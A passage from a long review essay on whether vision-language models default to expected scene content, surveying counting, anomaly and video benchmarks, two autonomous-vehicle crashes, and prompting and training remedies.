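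Indukuri and colleagues conclude that models often mistake oddity for danger. In one photograph from another collection, models took ketchup on a person for blood. The precision and recall figures are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it, because they combine false alarms on odd scenes with false alarms on ordinary ones. If the conclusion is right, it complicates the argument about rare hazards. Noticing an oddity pushes a model's report toward alarm, so the typical scene can hide a danger only if the model overlooks the oddity or explains it away. Asking the models to look for hazards on behalf of first responders probably also encouraged alarm, which a request for a plain description might not do.

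In the image set, 61% of the hazardous images were also anomalous, compared with 35% of the harmless ones. This supports premise 3 only superficially, because the researchers chose and generated the images, so the percentages don't apply to real places.

Better evidence for the link comes from real photographs. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) collected 361 photographs and screenshots from four Reddit forums for annoying, confusing or unsafe sights. The images contained 334 anomalies, and 52 were normal. Three people rated how surprising each anomaly was and how urgently it needed action. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.52, so anomalies that needed more urgent action tended to be more surprising. This supports premise 3, but only for things that people found odd enough to post. It doesn't cover the worker beside the excavator, because nobody would post that scene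 as a curiosity.

CAVE also tested whether eight models could describe the anomalies. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did best, with an F1 score of 57% using a multi-step prompt. F1 combines the share of anomalies found with the share of claimed anomalies that were real. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o did better on anomalies that people had rated as more surprising, and the ones it missed were often less severe. A crude version of the argument would predict the opposite. A large departure from the usual scene gives the model more evidence against its prior, so errors may cluster around modest departures, such as a car that looks normal but isn't moving.

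Missing objects were among the hardest anomalies for the models to detect, yet the easiest for them to explain. The models scored only about 28% at detecting that an expected object was absent, but about 95% when the researchers told them what was missing and asked why that was anomalous. They could usually explain why the object should have been there, but seldom used that information to detect its absence. For the guard rail, this suggests that asking directly "is there a rail along the edge?" is a better check than asking for a general description of the scene.

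*LADBench* (Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much the question matters. It contains more than 1,000 generated images with logical faults, some dangerous, such as a toddler feeding an alligator, and some harmless, such as a dolphin with gills. The researchers first gave each of seven models an image with no text. If the model didn't mention the fault, they told it that something was wrong, and if it failed again, they hinted at the type of fault. A model earned full marks for finding the fault unaided, two thirds after being told that something was wrong, and one third after the hint.

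Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score, 70.11%. Without any text, the models mentioned between 4% and 54% of the faults. Claude mentioned 46%, and its cumulative total rose to about 78% after it was told that something was wrong, so it could evidently detect many of the faults it had left out. Some of these omissions may not be perceptual errors, because a model that receives a picture without a question has not been told to look for faults. The same is largely true of a surveillance system that writes routine descriptions.

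Telling every model that something is wrong would not solve the problem, because it can make models invent faults in ordinary scenes. Kondapalli and colleagues also showed the models 100 ordinary photographs. With no text, GPT-5 invented no faults. Told that something was wrong, it answered correctly for only 10% of the photographs. Told only that there might be an anomaly and to look closely, it was right for 99%. The other models also invented many faults after the firm statement, and most recovered less fully with the softer wording. These models are no longer the newest, and LADBench doesn't score dangerous and harmless faults separately, so its percentages aren't miss rates for hazards. Still, the results show that a small change in wording can take a model from overlooking faults to inventing them.

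### Two accidents without a language model

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself at 45 mph struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but did not predict her path correctly or slow down for her.

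There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The NTSB gave this as the reason the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and added that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019). Pedestrians were uncommon there. A one-day count found 66 on a stretch of road that carried about 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. But it is not unusual for a person to cross away from a crosswalk, and a brick feature in the central strip looked like a path. In the terms used above, she was an ordinary road user in an unexpected place. The reaction rule in nuReasoning would give the seconds before this crash a low score because the vehicle did not respond to her.

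The crash had other causes besides the wrong classification. The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to leave emergency action to the human operator. She had been looking down while a television show streamed on her phone.

The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian, who ended up on the ground in the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then hit the pedestrian too. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the software based the car's response to a collision on features such as whether the impact was frontal or from the side and how severe it seemed. In many cases the right response was to pull over out of traffic. But when a person was on the ground in front of the car, the software could misjudge the collision and try to pull over when the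 car should have stayed still. The report notes that this could increase the risk of injury. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

Neither car used a language model. Uber's design associated pedestrians with crosswalks, and Cruise's software responded to an exceptional collision in a way that suited more common ones. A default toward expected categories can therefore come from design rules and conventional software, so removing the language model from a system would not necessarily remove the default. The resulting errors can affect what a vehicle does as well as what it reports, though two accidents are too few to establish how common such defaults are.

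ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with vehicles that become dangerous even though no component has broken, for instance because the software misreads a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can design and test against known hazardous scenarios, but they first have to discover the unknown ones through varied testing and experience on the road, until they have good evidence that few remain.

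A situation that is "unknown" in this sense need not be rare or atypical. People cross city streets away from crosswalks every day, but Uber's design did not account for it. A vision-language model has a similar gap wherever its training data lack a scene, even if the scene is familiar to local people. Larger collections of difficult clips will close only some of these gaps. WOD-E2E and nuReasoning both sort their clips into categories chosen in advance. Each includes a category for other scenes, but a search based on such a list mostly finds hazards that somebody has already thought of.

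## Pictures that contradict common knowledge

The fairest test of premise 1, that scene reports lean toward the expected, uses pictures whose content is clear to a person, such as a sharp close-up of a five-legged dog.

*CounterCount*, the test by Alzahrani and colleagues with the four-eared rabbit, follows this design. For each pair, an image generator made an ordinary picture, such as a parrot with two legs, and changed the number of one part while keeping the rest the same. The researchers checked every pair by hand. They kept most of the numbers small because models count large groups badly, and those mistakes would be hard to distinguish from a bias toward the usual number. A typical question was "How many legs does this parrot have?", with four answers to choose from: the number shown, the usual number and two others.

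Across 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are based on majority votes of 25 people per picture, who had all passed a short counting test. One person alone would probably do a little worse, but the scores still show that the altered pictures were easy to read.

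When the models answered wrongly about altered pictures, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced it a third of the time. Miscounting is also an unlikely explanation, because whenever the true and usual numbers differed by more than one, another option lay between them and was closer to the true number.

On an ordinary picture the usual number is also the right answer, so a correct answer does not show that the model used the image. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, behind the much smaller open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. Across all models, 39.1% of answers to altered pictures were the usual number. If the models answered the same share of ordinary pictures from memory, that would account for about 43% of their correct answers there. This rough estimate suggests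 that a long run of correct routine reports is weak evidence that a model would report a change.

On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when there were two parts to count to 20% when there were seven or more, as one would expect if counting is hard. Accuracy on ordinary pictures showed no such decline, which also suggests that the models were not counting there.

The tendency to give the usual answer also varied greatly with the subject. Models gave the usual number for 73% of altered insects and other bugs, but for only 9% of altered houses. A likely reason is that houses differ in how many chimneys they have, while insects nearly always have six legs. If so, models should make this error most often where the examples they learned from varied least.

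### Missing parts and extra parts

Models overlooked removed parts far more often than added ones. They gave the usual number in 64–67% of cases when the picture showed fewer parts than usual, such as a cat with three legs, and in 22–36% when it showed more. Difficulty with counting cannot explain this difference, since removing parts leaves fewer to count.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, found a smaller difference in the same direction with grids of dots and tally marks. Models counted the marks in an odd cell correctly 17% of the time when the researchers had removed a mark and 28% when they had added or replaced one.

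A model can detect an extra leg, but a missing leg leaves only background. In ordinary photographs, a leg that isn't visible is usually hidden behind another leg or outside the frame, so a model that infers four legs from three visible ones will nearly always be right about real cats. The same inference fails in *CounterCount*, where the images clearly show the place where the missing part should be.

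Many workplace hazards are missing parts of this kind, such as an absent guard rail, machine guard or manhole cover. Workers or stacked material often hide part of a rail, so it is reasonable to assume that the rail continues. The result also weakens the case for asking a model directly whether there is a rail along the edge, because every question in *CounterCount* named the part to be counted and the models still often counted missing parts as present.

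### Logos, chessboards and invented patterns

Vo and colleagues had found a much larger drop a year earlier, in five models from the first half of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They altered seven kinds of picture, for example by adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a Sudoku board. All five models answered every question about the originals correctly. On the altered versions they averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers were the ones that would normally be correct. On animals with an extra leg they scored 2%. Yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing scores 50%, raised the overall average, which is about 11% without them.

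When the researchers put the original and the altered animal side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time. This result is less striking than it looks because "no" was always the right answer and models tend to answer "yes", which is why Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions.

Asking again did not expose the errors either. Over five runs, two of the models gave their most common answer 93% of the time and reported an average confidence of 91%, so an overseer who repeated the question would mostly have received the same wrong answer.

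Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21 points, to 38%, and cut the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so about half of the lost usual answers were replaced by other mistakes. The background evidently helps trigger the usual answer, but counting remained hard without it. Accuracy may also have improved partly because the picture contained less that could be confused with the parts to be counted.

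The grid results show that the rest of an image can bias a model's answer even when the model has no prior knowledge of the subject. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have memorised them, yet 56% of the wrong counts matched the number that would fit the surrounding cells. On a building site where all edges but one have a rail, a model might similarly report a rail on the unprotected edge.

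Experiments with names suggest that "language prior", the term researchers often use for the source of such errors, fits only part of the effect. In *CounterCount*, replacing "parrot" with "animal" changed almost nothing. When Vo and colleagues did the reverse and added names such as "Nike" or "Sudoku" to neutral questions, the accuracy of two models fell by an average of 4.75 points. More than half of that drop came from the chess pictures. Accuracy on the animal pictures did not change, but it was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall.

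Both results make sense if the recognition prior is enough by itself in a photograph of a parrot, while the name matters more in an abstract diagram. The model may still have learned from its training text that parrots have two legs.

### Colours, materials and reversed roles

Vision-language models are known to be weak at counting, so the lean might be limited to counting. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 pairs of generated pictures. A third of the pairs changed a number, a third an attribute such as colour or material, and a third a relation, such as a mouse hunting a cat or a whale in a small fish tank. Eight models answered the same question about each picture in a pair separately.

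Average accuracy on four-choice questions fell from about 93% on the ordinary pictures to 67% on the altered ones. The average drop was about 29 points for attributes, 26 for numbers and 22 for relations. Depending on the model, 58% to 86% of the errors on altered pictures were the answer that common sense would suggest, compared with the third expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. This tendency may be stronger than measured, because some questions hinted at the correct answer, for instance by asking what was unusual about the whale's environment.

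With yes-or-no questions, the drop was smaller, from 92% to 75%. Those questions named both possibilities, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", which may have drawn attention to the odd one. But the four-way questions also included the unusual answer among the options, so mentioning it is not enough to prevent the larger drop.

The differences between models are as important as the average:

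| Model | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 81.7% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 95.6% | 74.4% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 64.7% | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 58.9% | 35.8 |

These scores are for the four-way questions. Chen and colleagues caution that Gemini's drop is small partly because it scored lower on ordinary pictures. However, Gemini was also the most accurate of the eight models on altered pictures, and on yes-or-no questions it did slightly better on altered pictures than on ordinary ones. The size of the lean therefore depends heavily on the model, and combining an image encoder with a language model does not always produce a strong one.

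Questions about things other than numbers are harder to write clearly. Vo and colleagues criticize ViLP, an earlier test on which the best model scored 70%, for unclear questions. One shows a horse with humps and asks which animal in the picture stores fat in its humps. A model that answers "camel" may have ignored the image, or it may have interpreted the question differently from the researchers. Questions about numbers avoid this problem, which is why so much of the evidence concerns counts of legs and stripes.

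A picture that conflicts with expectations can also distort a model's answers about the normal case. *VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025) distinguishes two assumptions a model may make: that what is generally true of a category holds for the example shown, and that a picture and the text beside it belong together. When the picture did not fit the text, the models understood the general concept less well. This effect was stronger than the effect of general knowledge on their answers about individual examples.

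### Unseen, or seen and overruled

When a model reports four legs on a five-legged dog, it may not have detected the fifth leg, or it may have represented the leg internally but left it out of the answer. A sharper camera or a better encoder could help with the first fault but not the second.

Vo and colleagues trained probes, the simple classifiers introduced earlier, on several thousand generated pictures of mammals with four or five legs to trace the leg-count information through the model. A probe told the two apart 95.26% of the time from the image encoder's output. Accuracy was 91% after the projector and 89% at the last layer of the language model. The complete model, a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

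The information was present almost to the end of the model's processing, but two details weaken the conclusion that prior knowledge overruled it. The same model scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, even though rectangles have no usual number and a probe reached 99%. Its language model, with half a billion parameters, seems to have been poor at counting in general. The probe may also have learned something other than the number of legs. If the generator left slight traces when it added a leg, a classifier trained on thousands of its pictures could detect those traces instead.

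Another approach is to measure attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Alzahrani and colleagues marked the parts to be counted in each picture and compared how much attention those parts received before right and wrong answers. They received 35% more before right answers in one model and 20% more in another. This suggests that models sometimes attend too little to the relevant area, but strong attention to it doesn't guarantee a right answer. Vo and colleagues show a model that attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four".

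To test whether neglect causes the errors, Alzahrani and colleagues increased the attention on the marked parts in 14 open models. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. The models had been getting about half of the altered pictures wrong, so this corrected roughly one error in fifteen. Neglect is a cause, but if it were the main one, directing attention to the right place should have helped much more.

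In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of the two possible answers at every layer of ten older open models. In a typical case, the picture showed a blue banana, and the answers were "blue" and "yellow". To get the scores, they applied the model's final output step to the internal state at each layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. "Blue" typically overtook "yellow" between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

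To check whether the failures began with a weaker image signal, they then measured how much the internal state differed between the blue banana and an ordinary yellow one. In every model, the average difference was similar before wrong and right answers, with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20. Probes could detect the colour a tenth of the way through the model, about equally well in both cases. This is good evidence that these errors didn't come from the encoder missing the colour.

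The rest of the study gives less support to the idea of an override. Its best predictor of success was the final gap between the two scores, but that gap is nearly the same thing as the answer. The researchers also replaced the internal state at the crossover layer with the one from the yellow banana, which changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 60–84% of cases. Nearly all of that effect came from the image tokens, so the image information at that layer controls the answer. But the replacement in effect gives the model a picture of a yellow banana, so the result doesn't show prior knowledge overriding the image.

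The models usually favoured the colour shown in the image. At the last layer, it scored higher than the object's usual colour in 58–96% of cases, and in at least 75% of cases for nine of the ten models. Expectation prevails more often in counting, possibly because the model has to separate the parts and keep track of them, whereas it can read a colour from almost any patch of the object.

Vo and colleagues also showed that the bias toward the usual answer and the failure to count are separate faults. They gave o4-mini labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, and a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, because most of the model's answers were now other wrong numbers.

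Together, these experiments suggest that the information was present in the model but unused, rather than missing. Most of them don't show that it was overruled, because a classifier trained to extract a number can succeed even if the model itself never worked the number out. The earlier study of three-legged ostriches comes closer to showing an actual reversal, but only for about 50–60% of the errors.

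### What warnings and longer reasoning gain

If the information is often present, a prompt or a small intervention might bring it out. Most attempts gained only a few points:

| Intervention | Source | Gain on altered pictures, in points | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that some images are altered | Alzahrani and colleagues | 4.3 | One extra instruction |
| Reasoning before the answer | Alzahrani and colleagues | 3.8 | More time |
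| More attention to the counted parts | Alzahrani and colleagues | 3.3 | Access to the model and the location of the parts |
| Instruction to rely only on the image | Vo and colleagues | 1.9 | One extra instruction |
| Request to double-check | Vo and colleagues | 2.7 | A second question |
| Background removed | Vo and colleagues | 21.1 | The location of the subject |
| Internal state shifted toward the visible colour | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | 1.4–3.8 | Access to the model and example pairs |

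*CounterCount* warned models that counts might be unrealistic and told them to count only what they could see. Average accuracy on altered pictures rose to 53.8%, still far below the human level. The warning did little harm on ordinary pictures, whereas *LADBench* made models invent faults by telling them firmly that something was wrong. A standing instruction like the one in *CounterCount* is therefore probably worth including, but it is unlikely to solve the problem.

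The largest gain required knowing which part of the scene might be abnormal. An operator who already knows this can crop the image to that part, but then the report isn't what alerts them to the danger.

People also lean toward the usual answer when they see a picture only briefly, but a longer look mostly corrects this. Vo and colleagues showed 78 volunteers the animals for between a fifth of a second and two seconds. After the shortest view, the volunteers counted the legs of altered animals correctly half of the time and gave the usual number in about a third of cases. After two seconds, they were right 94% of the time.

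Longer reasoning gives models a much smaller benefit. The 3.8-point figure in *CounterCount* comes from four open models. Alzahrani and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 without reasoning, so they might do better in normal use. In *CDH-Bench*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL beat the standard version of the same size by 17 points for the smallest model and about 8 for the largest. The two versions also differ in training, so not all of the gain comes from the longer reasoning.

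A model can also repeat the expectation in its reasoning trace instead of checking the picture. Chen and colleagues print the smallest Qwen3-VL model's reasoning about a person with six fingers on one hand. The model lists "thumb, index, middle, ring, pinky" as though counting, then chooses a wrong answer. This would look like a careful check to an overseer, although the list only names the usual five fingers.

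Examples and hints can appear to help more than they do. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 10% to 61% with the labelled examples and the hint. But 68 of the 91 altered animals were five-legged mammals, and one of the examples had five legs. A model that always answered "five" would have been right about 75% of the time, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-4.1 counted the legs.

Specialised training has worked better than instructions. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark the position of each object, counted the legs of the altered animals correctly in 74% of cases. Molmo-72B reached 90% when it pointed to the legs before answering. Telling the general models to locate each leg and then count made almost no difference. Moondream failed completely on the invented grids, but the animal results show that the altered pictures contained enough information to count the legs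 correctly, and that even a small model can learn to use it.

Using a larger model is a less reliable remedy. In *CounterCount*, larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, except in the Gemma-3 family. Vo and colleagues found the opposite in two older families, where the larger models gave the usual answer more often. Newer models are also improving unevenly. GPT-5 counted the pieces on altered chessboards correctly 85% of the time, compared with an average of 26% for earlier models, but got only 5% of the altered animals right.

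### Generated pictures with nothing at stake

Nearly all of this evidence comes from generated or edited pictures, and models might handle such pictures badly. High accuracy on the ordinary picture in each pair does not rule this out, because a model can answer correctly from memory. The pattern of errors is better evidence against this explanation, because the wrong answers should have been more scattered if the models had been unable to read the images. Vo and colleagues also drew their flags and game boards with code instead of an image generator, and found the same lean toward the usual answer.

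Disregarding an extra leg might also be sensible. Most five-legged dogs on the internet are probably faulty generated images, so a model might treat the fifth leg as a flaw in the picture instead of a fact about the dog. o4-mini's output did include doubts about whether some of the labelled examples were labelled correctly. But the warning in *CounterCount* made clear what the question meant, and with it the models regained only 4.3 of the 42 points they had lost.

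Real photographs offer some indirect support. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs that showed several cars of different colours. The models almost always gave a single answer. When the researchers told them to list the candidates first, the share of single answers fell, but it still ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 85% for Mistral Small 3.2. A fixed procedure of inspecting, judging and then deciding reduced the share to 8.5–12% in all five. This shows that a model's answer can fail to reflect evidence the model has just written down. But nothing in these photographs contradicted common knowledge, and people often ask about "the car" when they mean the most prominent one.

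A more serious limitation is that the pictures show harmless things. A sixth wheel or a blue banana calls for no reaction, and nothing in the questions indicated that a wrong count would matter. The prior against a real hazard may also be weaker than the prior against a five-legged dog, because training data contain many accounts of people who have fallen and vehicles that have broken down, but few of five-legged dogs. But real camera images are seldom as clear as these close-ups, which gives the prior more influence on the answer.

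The experiments therefore strongly support premise 1 for cases where a model recognises a familiar subject and one detail is wrong, but they do not show how large the lean is in dangerous scenes. A still picture also cannot test the expectation behind the report about the broken-down car, because that expectation concerns movement.

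## Videos in which the expected event does not happen

With video, researchers can test what a model predicts will happen next. In one clip used in *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a ball rolls toward a row of dominoes but passes beside them, and the dominoes stay up. GPT-4o reported that they fell. The gap between the ball and the dominoes was easy to see, and VideoLLaMA3, a small open model, identified it correctly when asked about a single frame.

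Their test, PriorPair, contains 828 matched pairs of videos, each about four seconds long, with 660 pairs for training and 168 for testing. In each pair, one video runs as expected and the other, set in a similar scene, does not. Six of the eight categories show impossible events: jumps in time, effects that come before their causes, objects that appear or vanish, objects that turn into something else, motion without a force, and interactions with an impossible result, such as a campfire burning under water. The other two show events that are possible but unexpected: near misses, like the ball and the dominoes, and actions without their usual consequence, such as a hammer that strikes glass without breaking it.

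For the impossible events, the models had to judge whether the video was physically valid. For the possible ones, they had to judge whether a named event, such as "The cup shatters", had occurred. A pair counts only if the model judges both of its videos correctly:

pair score = (100 / N) × Σ (c⁺ᵢ × c⁻ᵢ)

Here N is the number of pairs, c⁺ᵢ is 1 if the model is right about the expected video of pair i and 0 otherwise, and c⁻ᵢ is defined the same way for the unexpected video. A model that always gives the expected answer gets half of the videos right but scores zero on pairs, while random guessing would score about 25% on pairs.

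InternVL2.5-8B, an open model, was correct on 98.81% of the expected videos and 13.10% of the unexpected ones. Its pair score was also 13.10%, about half the score expected from coin flips. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among the models without special training, getting 32.74% of pairs right, and GPT-4o reached 30.95%.

A tendency to agree could produce such a large gap between the two kinds of video, but poor visual perception would not. "Valid" and "occurred" were always the right answers for videos showing the expected event, so a model that tends to agree would get the same scores as one that follows its expectations. Telling these two explanations apart requires looking at what the models wrote before their verdicts.

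### Wrong descriptions and wrong verdicts

Zhao and colleagues had the models describe each video, explain it, and then give a verdict. For the 168 unexpected test videos, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether InternVL2.5-8B's descriptions contained the decisive fact.

When the event was possible but unexpected, the model stated the decisive fact correctly for only 15 of 41 videos. Its verdict was wrong for only one of those 15. In one example, a hand stopped short of a cabinet handle, and an untrained model described it grasping the handle. In another, someone operated a lighter that did not ignite, and the model described a flame. A habit of agreeing doesn't fully explain these false descriptions, but the question had already named the event, which may have suggested the false detail. *FADE* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested whether models can find anomalies in video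 when the question doesn't point to them.

With videos of impossible events, the model also had a second fault. It sometimes judged a video physically valid even when it described the anomaly correctly. It gave a correct description in only 9 of 127 videos and judged 6 of those 9 valid, though nine cases are too few for a reliable rate. Far more often, it failed to mention the anomaly or described it wrongly.

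Models can also invent an ordinary cause for an anomaly. When GPT-4o was shown dominoes falling without the ball touching them, it invented a transfer of kinetic energy. Training VideoLLaMA3 on physics questions made this worse, because the model then used correct physical concepts to describe more elaborately a collision that had not happened. A detailed, technically fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has described the event correctly.

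Real hazards are all possible events, so the 41 videos of possible events are more relevant to rare hazards than the 127 videos of impossible ones. In those 41, the verdict nearly always matched the description, so an overseer who checked for contradictions between them would have caught almost none of the errors.

### Accidents that did not happen

A model's bias toward the expected outcome can lead it to miss a real accident or to report one that did not happen, depending on what the video has already shown. Standing dominoes are an ordinary sight, but once a ball is rolling toward them, the expected outcome is that they fall. Similarly, in a near miss where a forklift reverses toward a worker and stops half a metre away, the model could report that the forklift hit him.

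GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and InternVL2.5-8B all did worse on near misses than on actions without their usual consequence. GPT-4o correctly judged 7 of the 22 near-miss pairs and 10 of the 19 pairs in which an action lacked its usual consequence. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged 5 and 8, and InternVL2.5-8B 4 and 11. Part of the difference may come from perception, because a near miss can depend on a narrow gap and the models received only 16 frames of each video, about four per second.

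PriorPair used everyday objects, so its results don't show how often models falsely report traffic or workplace accidents. That rate probably depends on their training videos. People film dominoes to show them falling, and they are more likely to upload dashcam footage if it ends in a crash. On an ordinary street, however, nearly all vehicles that approach each other pass safely. A model trained largely on uploaded clips might predict more collisions than occur, and one trained on continuous camera footage might predict fewer.

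In premise 1, "expectation" has to mean what is expected to happen next in the particular scene, which is not always harmless. A report of an invented accident wastes an operator's time but gives them a reason to check the footage. A false report that the forklift stopped safely gives them no such reason.

### Events that do not fit the story

When a surveillance report covers several minutes, a model can leave out an event because it doesn't fit the rest. *NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting a clip from one video into another. Models were asked to describe 9,000 of these combined videos, which averaged 199 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out 19.1% of the inserted events and 15.3% of the original ones, while GPT-4o left out 40.1% and 26.3%.

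The researchers attribute the omissions to a preference for coherent stories, but their most direct comparison doesn't isolate that cause. LLaVA-NeXT-Video omitted 68% of the events when it was given the inserted clip alone and 83% when it was given the combined video, but it received eight frames of the clip in the first case and only one in the second. The smaller number of frames may be enough to explain the higher omission rate.

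More frames did help another model, mPLUG-Owl3, which omitted 57% of inserted events when given 8 frames per video and 34% when given 64. LLaVA-NeXT-Video did not improve with more frames. A system that samples only a few frames to save computing power may therefore miss a short event that it would have caught with more.

LLaVA-OneVision missed inserted clips more often when they resembled the surrounding video. As with the photographs in *CAVE*, the strangest events were not always the easiest to miss.

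### Results from newer models

Most of these models are at least a year old. *When Perception Collides with Priors* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison. Its test, TheaterBench, has 984 generated videos that begin and end normally but contain an impossible event in the middle, such as a banana turning into a phone. The models had to choose from four accounts of what happened, one of which described the normal course of events.

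Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly for 74.1% of these videos and the newer Gemini 3 Flash for 87.7%. But Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash on normal videos (93.5% versus 100%) and when told to ignore the video and answer from common sense (81.8% versus 96.8%). It may have given more weight to the video in general, even when it should not have.

Other models leaned much further in one direction. InternVL3.5 identified the impossible event in 28.8% of the videos, barely better than guessing, but gave the common-sense answer 61.3% of the time when asked for it. LLaVA-Video identified the impossible event in 72.6% of the videos but gave the common-sense answer only 27.7% of the time. Not all vision-language models favor the expected event, so a developer can't assume that a different model will make the same kind of error.

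Tong and colleagues also replaced the videos with written descriptions, and InternVL3.5's accuracy on the impossible events rose from 28.8% to 99.2%. The right option was a description of the event too, so the model could have found it by matching words. The higher accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that the model can accept a strange event once it has a correct description.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made both models worse at identifying the impossible event. InternVL3.5 fell to 13.1% and LLaVA-Video to 60.6%. Tong and colleagues suggest that the longer text drew attention away from the video. Neither is a current frontier model, so longer reasoning may work better in models trained for it.

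### What training on matched pairs changes

Zhao and colleagues tried to correct this bias with brief training on the 660 PriorPair training pairs. The model learned to write an observation, then an explanation, then a verdict. Both videos in a pair contributed to the same parameter update, so that the training emphasised the difference between them. Training InternVL2.5-8B took about three hours on four graphics processors.

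| Model | Expected videos judged correctly | Unexpected videos judged correctly | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, before | 98.81% | 13.10% | 13.10% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, after | 92.26% | 50.60% | 45.83% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, before | 97.62% | 14.88% | 13.69% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, after | 84.52% | 51.19% | 41.67% |

After training, both small models outscored Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs, but they had been trained on the same kinds of event and Gemini had not. About half of InternVL2.5-8B's gain came from the training videos alone. It reached 29.17% when trained to give only verdicts, on videos that were not kept in pairs.

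The descriptions improved less than the verdicts. The trained model gave correct verdicts on 56 of the 127 impossible events, but only 34 of those verdicts followed a correct description. In the other 22 cases, it rightly judged the video invalid without correctly stating what was wrong. An operator who received such a warning would know that something was odd but might look for the wrong thing.

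The choice of training examples also mattered. Training only on impossible events lowered InternVL2.5-8B's score on possible but unexpected pairs from 36.59% to 29.27%. Training only on possible but unexpected events raised that score to 63.41% but lowered the score on impossible pairs from 5.51% to 1.57%. Training on both gave 60.98% on the possible pairs and 40.94% on the impossible ones. Training on impossible events alone therefore can't be relied on to help a model notice possible but unexpected ones, such as a forklift stopping in time.

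Mistakes on expected videos matter more in ordinary use, where unexpected events are rare, than in a test where half of the videos are unexpected. Suppose 1 clip in 1,000 is unexpected and InternVL2.5-8B is as accurate as it was in the test, both before and after training. In 100,000 clips, the model would judge about 38 more unexpected clips correctly after training, but misjudge about 6,500 more expected ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is.

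Asking the models for an observation first, without training them, gave no consistent gain. Zhao and colleagues tested this on *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark of simulated possible and impossible events. Accuracy went from 50.20% to 49.11% for InternVL2.5-8B and from 49.01% to 49.80% for VideoLLaMA3, where guessing would give 50%. This is a weak test of the request, because the trained models also stayed close to chance, at 51.09% and 52.27%. But the untrained models also scored low on the PriorPair videos, even though they had described those videos before judging them.

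On *IntPhys 2*, training mostly made InternVL2.5-8B answer "impossible" more often. Before training, it gave that answer for about 7% of the impossible videos and 7% of the possible ones. Afterwards, it did so for about 57% of the impossible videos and 55% of the possible ones. The model no longer leaned strongly toward "possible", but it could still hardly tell the two kinds of video apart.

*TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off. Its test, ImplausiBench, pairs each of 150 real videos with a generated one that starts from the same frame but breaks the laws of physics. The researchers asked models whether the events looked real or implausible and why, and people judged whether each answer described the video correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about all of the real videos but only 41.3% of the implausible ones, even though the question had suggested that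 something might be wrong.

Motamed and colleagues then trained LLaVA-NeXT with an added component that follows moving objects from frame to frame. Its accuracy on implausible videos rose from 3.3% to 52.7%, but its accuracy on real videos fell from 98.7% to 47.3%. Ordinary training on the same material, without the component, caused a similar fall. When the model only had to label each video real or implausible, it recognised 84% of the implausible ones but also called nearly 43% of the real ones implausible. It could distinguish them to some extent, but it raised far too many false alarms for routine footage.

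Larger sets of matched videos might help, but PriorPair needs expert checking, which limits its size. Kim and colleagues trained on reversed and mirrored clips, which need no human labels because a program can change the correct answer along with the clip. This works well for direction, speed and order, but it can't turn footage of a collision into footage of a near miss, which someone still has to film, edit or generate.

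### Surprise without words

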